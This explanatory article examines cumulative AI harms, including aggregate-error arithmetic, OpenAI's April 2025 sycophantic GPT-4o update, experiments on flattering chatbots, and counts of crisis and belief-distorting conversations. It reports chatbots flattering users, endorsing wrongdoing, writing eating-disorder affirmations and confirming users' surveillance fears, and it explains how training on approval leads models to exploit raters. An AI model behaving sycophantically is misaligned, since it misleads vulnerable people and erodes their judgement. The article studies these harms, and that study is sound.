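# Cumulative and unforeseen harms from the gradual growth of AI

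## What cumulative and unforeseen harm means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions and carry out tasks have spread through daily life since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the discussion of their risks concerns single events, such as someone building a weapon with a chatbot's help or a failure across a power grid. Harm can also build up from many ordinary uses, hardly any of which would be worth a complaint.

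Suppose a chatbot tells someone the wrong deadline for returning a faulty kettle. The customer goes to the shop a week late, loses forty dollars, and may well blame the shop. If similar errors about returns, parking fines and gym memberships affect several hundred thousand people a month, the losses total millions of dollars, but each person's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit.

Cumulative harm occurs when events that are each minor or acceptable become serious through their number, repetition or interaction. Aggregate harm is the total harm from all uses of a system in a period, whether it comes from a million small losses or three enormous ones. Unforeseen harm is harm whose kind, size or route had not been recognised by developers, users or regulators when the system went into use. Cumulative harm can be foreseen, as with exhaust fumes, which drivers know about.

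Harm is sometimes unforeseen because nobody knows that kind of harm exists. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators and spray cans for decades before chemists worked out in the 1970s that these gases destroy ozone.

Sometimes people foresee a kind of harm but misjudge its scale. Deepfakes, which are realistic but synthetic images and recordings, were already a stock example of AI misuse when Zwetsloot and Dafoe surveyed the field in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). But expecting deepfakes is very different from expecting the number that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, later produced. At the peak, it generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites this figure from the group AI Forensics. On that paper's severity scale, a single image might score 2 or 3, and the whole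 episode 4 or 5.

Sometimes people understand every part of a system but miss what the parts do together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways before 1914, which ran as their builders intended. On one well-known reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to cause the First World War and widen it.

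Different measures would have helped in different cases. Counting reveals when a known kind of harm has grown beyond expectations, but it misses harms that nobody has thought to count. Studying the parts of a system separately misses harms that arise from their interaction.

### A formula for aggregate harm

A simple product gives the total, at least in outline:

**aggregate harm = exposure × error rate × share of errors acted on × average loss − harm that would have occurred anyway**

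Exposure is the number of people or uses that the system could affect. The error rate is the share of outputs or actions that are wrong by a stated standard, so it depends heavily on which standard is used. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should judge a business plan by the viability of the business and not by how satisfied a rater is with it. By that standard, a plan that satisfies the rater could still be an error. Many errors have no effect because the user notices them or never acts on them, so the third factor is the share of errors that someone acts on. The average loss is calculated over only those errors. The last term, the counterfactual, is what would have happened without the AI system, for example if the user had searched the web or had no advice.

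Some invented figures show how the product behaves. Let the chatbot of the kettle example improve while its use grows eightfold.

| | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 million | 800 million |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Wrong answers | 2 million | 4 million |
| Wrong answers acted on (10%) | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Loss at $40 each | $8 million | $16 million |

The chatbot has become four times as reliable, and each user would be right to say that it has improved, but total losses have doubled. The total number of errors rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

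This calculation leaves out the counterfactual, which can reverse the result. Suppose people who look up such things for themselves go wrong 3% of the time, and act on their mistakes as often as chatbot users do. In the earlier month, their 100 million questions would have cost them $12 million without the chatbot and $8 million with it, a saving of $4 million. In the later month, if all 800 million questions would otherwise have gone to a search engine, the saving is $80 million. But perhaps most of those questions are new ones that nobody would have asked or acted on before the chatbot made asking so easy. If only 100 million of them replace a search, the harm that would have occurred anyway stays at $12 million, and the chatbot now does $4 million of net damage a month. The chatbot's error rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what people would have done instead,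 which is usually the hardest of the five quantities to find out.

Benefits other than avoided mistakes, such as time saved or a refund that someone would never have thought to claim, are counted separately and weighed against the harm. They may well be larger than the harm, but they may also go to different people, so that one user saves an hour while another is still out forty dollars.

Two simplifications in the formula may make it inaccurate. First, an average loss can hide a few very large ones. If one in 10,000 of the later month's 400,000 wrong actions costs $1 million instead of $40, those 40 cases add $40 million, more than twice the total for all the others. A survey of a thousand people who had acted on a wrong answer would probably miss all 40. Second, the formula assumes that the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many others occur. If a navigation app sends a thousand drivers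 down the same side street, they lose far more in total than a thousand times what a single driver would have lost there.

### Growing use, falling error rates and larger tasks

ChatGPT's weekly users grew more than eightfold in two years, from 100 million in 2023 to more than 800 million in 2025, according to figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026, twelve times the 2023 figure.

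The number of users probably understates the growth in exposure. By Altman's figures, traffic through OpenAI's interface for software developers grew thirtyfold over the same two years, from 200 million to 6 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that people use the technology more deeply as they gain confidence in it. Confidence would also tend to raise another factor, since someone who trusts an answer is less likely to check it before acting.

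Error rates have been falling at the same time, in some places faster than use has grown. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) reported results from an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions. Responses with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with GPT‑5.6 Luna, the new default model for free users, than with the older GPT‑5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT‑5.6 Sol, the model for subscribers. Weekly users grew by a fifth, from the billion OpenAI counted at the time to 1.2 billion by late September. With 1.2 times the use and 38% of the earlier error rate, the number of faulty responses falls by more than half.

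That holds if the test resembles what people really ask, and if each person asks as much as before. The second condition is doubtful because the same release gave free users unlimited text chats. Use per person would have to rise about 2.2 times to cancel the improvement. The announcement has no figures for use per person or for the severity of the remaining errors.

The best-known calculation of total errors from a real AI product multiplies the error rate of AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results, by the number of Google searches. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi checked 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had moved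 to a newer model. The Miami Herald applied these results to more than 5 trillion searches a year and estimated that there were tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

Estimates of the yearly total differ by about a factor of two, even when they draw on the same study. TechSpot gives more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, or about 500 billion a year, while Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gives 225 billion a year. An error rate of nine per cent across 5 trillion searches a year would produce 450 billion wrong answers, so Chandler's figure fits only if a summary appears on about half of all searches, while TechSpot's requires one on every search. There is also reason to question the error rate. Many searches are not factual questions (people type in the name of a shop to reach its website), and Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes".

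The larger gap is that the study did not measure the rest of the formula. The Decoder points out that it did not test whether ordinary search results would have served people better, so the counterfactual is missing. A count of wrong answers also doesn't show how many readers acted on them or what harm resulted. The Decoder does report Oumi's finding that 56% of the correct answers could not be confirmed from the pages Google linked to, up from 37% with the older model. The summaries became more accurate but harder to check, and readers who cannot check them are less likely to catch the 9% that are wrong.

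Larger tasks raise the remaining factor, the loss per error. A chatbot that gets a deadline wrong costs its user the price of a kettle. An agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, may cancel the wrong insurance policy. If each of the 400,000 wrong actions in the invented example cost $400 instead of $40, the monthly loss would rise from $16 million to $160 million with no change in use or reliability. The error rate would have to drop from 0.5% to 0.05% to bring the loss back to $16 million.

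OpenAI's agents, which it calls dots, illustrate the shift from chatbots to AI that acts on its own. They run all the time and act without a prompt. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes how, with the user's permission, they sign in to website accounts with stored passwords and pay for purchases. A chatbot's error has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent has often acted already, so the share of errors acted on rises towards 100% unless there is a safeguard. For dots, the user has to confirm every payment, though how much this protects them depends on how carefully they read the confirmations when they get many in a week. Agents are also completing longer tasks. Their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete at a given success rate, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, is growing quickly.

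### Why small harms are hard to see

The customer with the kettle reports nothing because there is hardly anything to report. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that such harms go unseen because they don't stand out, are hard to trace to a cause, and are hard to measure.

How noticeable a harm is depends on whether it leaves a trace. Anyone can copy and share a dangerous answer, but a slow change in how much a user relies on an assistant, or in how willing they are to hear other views, leaves no comparable trace. A supportive reply can look proper to a reviewer who has not read the previous forty.

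Attribution means establishing that an AI system contributed to a particular harm. A person who grows more isolated while using a chatbot may be isolated because of it, or may have turned to it out of loneliness, or both. Attribution is even harder when a system is widely used. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one person in seven worldwide. If they were a representative sample of humanity, about one in seven people who went bankrupt or ended an engagement in a given week would be users by coincidence alone. Any claim of harm therefore requires evidence that the outcome occurs more often than its base rate, which is how common it is in the population whether or not AI is involved.

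Harm is difficult to measure because someone has to decide which outcome to follow, for how long, and what to compare it with. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, with worse for others, and with little or no difference for the rest. The average effect across such a group can be near zero even though some members are worse off. Researchers can split the data into ever smaller subgroups, but this produces false findings unless they design the analysis well.

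The main example in the paper is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same account, learns which explanations the person accepts, and tailors its reassurance to those explanations. Li and colleagues present this as a scenario to investigate, not something they have observed.

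The effect here builds within one person, unlike in the kettle example, where small losses add up across strangers. The order and repetition of the replies matter as much as their number. The formula above misses this harm if its unit is the single answer, because no answer is wrong, so the error rate and the calculated harm are both zero whatever happens to the person. Measuring the harm requires a longer unit, such as one person's use over three months, and a standard for what would count as a bad three months.

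Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the general tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They specifically reject the inference that a system is safe for sustained use because testers found no unacceptable response in a sample of its outputs. Longer test conversations do not fix the problem if the testers grade only the final answer. Li and colleagues do not rank gradual harms above catastrophic ones, and they allow that accumulated effects might contribute to a catastrophe. Here they draw on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse beyond recovery. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe would instead come from one abrupt event.

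The thesis is persuasive as a point about evidence, because tests of single outputs cannot settle how months of use affect people. By itself, it gives no reason to think that prolonged use is harmful, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. People also learn through repetition, and advice is supposed to change what they think. Studies of AI companions have found momentary relief from loneliness with use over a week. Li and colleagues therefore ask anyone who alleges harm to name the adverse outcome and examine its connection with AI use.

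One experiment they discuss shows how hard it is to establish that connection. Fang and colleagues followed people through four weeks of extended chatbot use, assigning them to different modes and types of conversation. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to the measured outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but their heavier use may have been a symptom of their troubles rather than a cause. The study is therefore not a safe basis for either alarm or reassurance, and four weeks is short compared with the years over which people may keep an assistant.

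### Accidents, misuse and structure

Gradual harm also fits badly into the usual division of AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, examining how a technology changes the environment and incentives that shape people's decisions. From this perspective, AI could damage a society even if no system malfunctions and nobody obviously misuses one. Their test for a structural risk is whether it would stay much the same if one person had behaved differently. They suggest that when studying an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

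Structural risk and cumulative harm are different ideas, though they often overlap. The kettle losses are the sum of many very small accidents, and the Grok images are the sum of many acts of misuse. The endlessly reassuring assistant seems to involve neither accident nor misuse, because the user wants comfort, the company wants satisfied users, and the software does roughly what its makers trained it to do. Finding a cause in that case requires looking at what the company rewards and what its competitors offer.

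A later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, acknowledges that the structural category overlaps with the other two, and that defining it as the risks in which structural causes are especially important would leave its boundaries vague. A fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 shows the overlap. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a plain accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

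## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, April 2025

For a few days in April 2025, ChatGPT behaved much like the endlessly reassuring assistant that Li and colleagues imagine. OpenAI had just updated GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, ChatGPT wrote some, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

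The account of events inside OpenAI comes from two of the company's posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* of 29 April 2025 and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* of 2 May 2025. It is therefore the company's own version, though it does not make the company look good.

### How the update passed review

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Each combined many small adjustments that staff had first tested separately. The April update changed how the model used user feedback and its memory of users, and added more recent data. One change added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

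Staff then ran the usual checks. The new version did well on standard question sets covering maths, coding and conversation. It also did well in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of people using the old one.

Experienced staff also chat with each new model before release, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said this one felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

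The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Those categories don't include everyday flattery, such as agreeing with a user who wants to hear that his brother is entirely to blame for a quarrel.

OpenAI released the update with good numbers, despite the unease of a few staff members. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff knew from early feedback that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

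OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call", but that was harder to see at the time. Expert testers may well find something odd about most new models, and OpenAI doesn't say how often such doubts had turned out to be groundless. The A/B test was a clearer failure. It tracked ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. If people like being flattered, a sycophantic model can do better on all three, so the fault would probably have shown up as an improvement.

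### How training on approval produces flattery

The last stage of training a model like GPT‑4o is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI uses many signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

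A weakness of user ratings is that they arrive too early. Someone who asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles will rate the answer within a minute or so, but won't know for a year whether the advice was good. The rating mostly measures how the answer felt. OpenAI said in its first post that it had focused too much on this kind of short-term feedback.

Say that a candid reply about the candles scores 80 out of 100 on the main reward signal, and 50 on user ratings. A flattering reply scores 50 on the main signal and 90 on ratings. User ratings start with 10% of the total weight, and the developer is considering three changes that would each add another 15 percentage points. (All these numbers are made up.)

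| | Weight of user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 10% | 77 | 54 |
| With any one change | 25% | 72.5 | 60 |
| With all three | 55% | 63.5 | 72 |

The candid reply still scores well above the flattering one after any one of the three changes, but the flattering reply scores higher when all three are combined. Training then pushes the model towards replies like it. The flattering reply moves ahead once user ratings carry more than about 43% of the weight.

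OpenAI's explanation roughly follows this pattern. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The real changes were more varied than the reward weights in the table, and included newer data, for example. The explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither post reports an experiment that removes the changes one at a time.

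A model can become flattering without anyone intending it. *Helpful, harmless, honest*, a paper on the limits of training with human feedback, describes sycophancy as one possible result of taking helpfulness to an extreme, because a reply that assumes the user is right looks more helpful. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode similarly describes models that exploit their raters' quirks, so that their answers look better without being better.

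### What OpenAI had not foreseen

Sycophancy was a known problem before the update. In 2023, Wei and colleagues were working on ways to reduce it. *Helpful, harmless, honest* recounts a result in which models became much worse at simple arithmetic when the user claimed that one plus one made 956,446. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT‑4o for some time, and the company was also researching emotional reliance. But OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy or emotional reliance before release.

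OpenAI did not expect that combining changes that had each looked like an improvement would make the model sycophantic, or that sycophancy would now matter so much. It wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Sycophancy is more serious when a user is deciding whether to stop speaking to a sister than when they want feedback on a limerick. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a hundred asked it about a decision like that, that would be 5 million people.

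The risk could therefore have grown even if the model had not changed, because people were asking it different questions. A test written for the uses of early 2024 would have missed some of that growth. But a basic check for sycophancy was feasible before April 2025, and would have had a fair chance of catching a change that users noticed within days.

### One conversation with a flattering model

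Neither of OpenAI's posts includes measurements of how the update affected users. Experiments published a year later give some idea of how a flattering model can affect people.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first reports how often 11 leading models, including GPT‑4o, endorsed what a user had done. The researchers selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. When given statements about dubious actions, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto some work, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

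The 47% is less alarming than it looks because it covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave about 1,400 such replies for 6,560 statements. If the models replied to every statement, they explicitly approved in roughly a tenth of all replies.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot set either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it. Those who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, or 25% higher than the other group. They were also half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship.

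The other two experiments, in which people read a single reply while imagining themselves in someone else's quarrel, produced larger effects, up to 62% and 28%. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human did not significantly change their judgments of the quarrel. When participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

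Participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar questions. A thumbs-up button would pick up this kind of approval. The paper's title uses the word "dependence", which is a strong term for a stated intention to return after one exchange.

The main weakness of the experiments is the lack of a neutral chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues left out because people often took neutral replies as approval. They compared a chatbot that endorsed people with one that disapproved, so the one-point gap could come from flattery making people more self-righteous, criticism making them more contrite, or both.

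### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had GPT‑4o write a reply, then used a second pass to remove any affirming language. In a side experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. Cheng and colleagues asked somewhat different questions, but the result suggests disapproval may account for a good part of the gap they found.

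The main experiment lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical support could do harm.

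The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one. Effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is small by convention.

| Outcome | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI, relative to friends and family, for advice | 0.19 higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
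| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

On the seven-point scale, satisfaction averaged 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral one. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56% of the time.

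The evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. Ibrahim and colleagues named four main outcomes in advance, and only the inclination to ask the AI clearly changed. Satisfaction was a preregistered but exploratory measure. They measured it in weekly surveys that the group without a chatbot did not take, so the finding compares flattery with neutral advice from an AI and does not show whether either is better or worse than no AI.

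Small effects can still matter across a large population, as the paper argues. Suppose 5% of people are so dissatisfied with their social lives that it harms them. If satisfaction follows a bell curve and everyone's falls by 0.2 standard deviations, that share rises to about 7.4%. Among 100 million users, that would be another 2.4 million people, though hardly any of them would have changed enough for a friend to notice. The calculation assumes that the effect lasts, that it is about the same for everyone, and that people outside the experiment discuss such things as often as its participants did. The second assumption has some support, since the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more agreeable personalities.

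It is less clear whether the harm builds up within one person. The shift towards asking the AI appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a one-time change than a gradual increase. Participants did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot over the weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so the experiment could not show what happens when a model learns which reassurances a person accepts.

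### Why heavy use does not show cause

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-week experiment that Li and colleagues discuss. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions made no significant difference, and the experiment did not test sycophancy.

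The finding of no difference comes from a revised report. The first version, from March 2025, reported some small differences. For instance, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the assignment affected how long people used the chatbot, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the more expressive voice. Someone who used it for six minutes a day was a fairly heavy user in the text group but about average in the expressive voice group. Comparing people with equal times therefore loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

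The heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. But they had chosen how much to use it beyond the daily minimum. A woman whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might talk to the chatbot more because her evenings were empty, and finish the month lonelier than she began. Her data would look the same as if the chatbot had made her lonely. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day wouldn't account for the break-up, because it came later.

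It is also possible that heavy use crowds out friends. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by asking half the participants to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and the other half for thirty. They would then compare the groups as assigned, whether or not everyone complied. The study by Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but they point out that holidays or the season could explain that.

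### Tests since the update

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, including problems with personality, even when A/B tests look good. It planned an extra trial with volunteers for some updates, and promised to give more weight to the judgment of staff who talk to the model. Under those rules, testers who found a model slightly off would have had a better chance of stopping its release.

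OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several default personalities, which may not help much. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice.

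Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, because sycophancy brings users back. The April episode is partial evidence against this, since users complained and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But that flattery was embarrassingly crude. In the experiments, participants often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "honest", and people who see a model that way are unlikely to complain.

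Academic researchers have built their own tests. One, called ELEPHANT, examines how models respond to each side of a moral conflict. According to *When the market asks no price*, models affirmed both sides in 48% of cases. Such tests are useful because nobody has to decide who was right. If a model backs each side in turn, its answer probably depends on who is asking.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead analysed tens of thousands of real conversations. That 2026 analysis, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that sycophancy was most common in relationship advice. Users can push a model towards agreeing with them, so a test with one polite question may underestimate the rate of sycophancy.

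The experiments are a poor guide to how sycophantic the newest models are. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested included GPT‑4o and Meta's Llama 3. Ibrahim and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT‑4o in experiments they ran between January and April 2026. ChatGPT's free users now get GPT‑5.6 Luna, and its rate of sycophancy could be well below the 51% in the Reddit test, or above it. OpenAI found that Luna makes fewer factual errors, but a reply can get every fact right and still tell people what they want to hear.

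## Counting rare but serious conversations with chatbots

The experiments on flattery measured small average shifts among volunteers and could hardly have detected rarer, more serious harm, such as a man coming to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that his neighbours are spying on him. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions (false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence), and mania is abnormally raised mood and energy. At OpenAI's estimated rate, the 1,364 people in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues would have included about one person with such signs.

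Studying events this rare requires a very large number of conversations, and the companies that run the chatbots hold that data. OpenAI published a count in October 2025, and a team led by Anthropic researchers published another in January 2026. Their best-known figures, 0.07% and 0.076%, measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence.

### Users who show signs of a crisis

The first count comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people in the table are based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

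| Signs in a given week | Share of users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. The message figure for suicide also covers more than the user figure, since it includes indirect hints of suicidal thoughts.

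In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) make the same conversion for psychosis and suicide, but caution that nobody outside the company has validated the shares. If the same shares applied to the 1.2 billion users in September 2026, 840,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning.

A weekly figure is hard to convert into a yearly one. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week. The actual number is somewhere in between, and depends on how long episodes last and how much people use ChatGPT during them.

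The shares of messages are lower than the shares of users because people in a crisis also ask about recipes and homework. If users with signs of psychosis or mania send about as many messages as everyone else, roughly one in seven of their messages shows those signs.

These figures don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. If a woman is already manic when she opens the app and ChatGPT persuades her to ring her doctor, she counts the same as a man it has convinced that he is a prophet. A chatbot that answered every such user perfectly could produce similar figures. In the formula for aggregate harm, OpenAI's count belongs under exposure, because it estimates how many people are in a state where a bad reply could do serious damage.

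### Conversations that could distort someone's beliefs

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could lead people to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), make moral judgments that are really the chatbot's (value judgment distortion), or act in ways that don't fit their own values (action distortion). One example of action distortion is sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

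AI models did the sorting, so no employee had to read the private conversations:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It kept 110,233, about 7% of the sample.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, while telling a user that he is right about the government plot is severe.
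3. If a conversation was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as regret over a message already sent. The researchers call this "actualised" distortion.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048%, or about 720, and actualised action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270. The actualised cases also include conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe conversations that ended in a false belief.

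In one group of severe conversations, which lasted 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude answered stories of stalking and surveillance with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Across the moderate and severe cases, it mostly agreed with what users already suspected and rarely made up facts. Users then built on its agreement, and some went on to end relationships or confront the supposed conspirators.

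The rates differ greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which makes up about 40% of Claude's conversations and so pulls the average down. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship would probably have a much higher average, even if its replies were just as good.

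Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those with actualised reality distortion. Those with actualised action distortion got a far smaller share than average. Someone who has taken on a false belief usually doesn't know that something went wrong, unlike someone who regrets sending a message.

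Among these rated conversations, distortion potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Claude's replies may have got worse, or users may have begun to confide in it more. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may rate a conversation just to complain about one, which would make troubled conversations a larger share of those rated.

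Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. This figure illustrates scale and is not a count of conversations on Claude. They assumed the 100 million, which they consider conservative given the size of ChatGPT, and they expect rates to vary substantially between companies.

A conversation with the potential for harm may also lead to none. A user who is told that her ex is "clearly a narcissist" may ignore it. A man who discusses the same plot in twenty conversations is counted twenty times, so 76,000 conversations could involve far fewer people.

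The actualised figures come closer to measuring harm. Sharma and colleagues think they are probably too low, because people who act on bad advice may never return to the conversation to say how it turned out. But the figures are too low only if the classifier raises few false alarms.

### How false alarms distort a rare figure

Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million conversations, of which 0.05% are really dangerous. A classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (These figures are invented.)

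| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Harmless | 99,950,000 | 99,950 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 144,950 |

The company would report a rate of about 0.145%, nearly three times the true one, and only 31% of its flags would be right. The classifier is good, correctly passing 99.9% of harmless conversations, but these are so common that its false alarms outnumber its correct flags. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

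Anyone who knew both error rates could estimate the true rate by subtracting 0.1% from 0.145% and dividing the result by 0.9, which gives 0.05%. But a small mistake about the error rates changes this estimate greatly. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.14% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, the same reported rate would mean that only about 0.006% of conversations were dangerous.

False alarms also hide changes. If the number of dangerous conversations halved, the reported rate would fall only from 0.145% to 0.122%.

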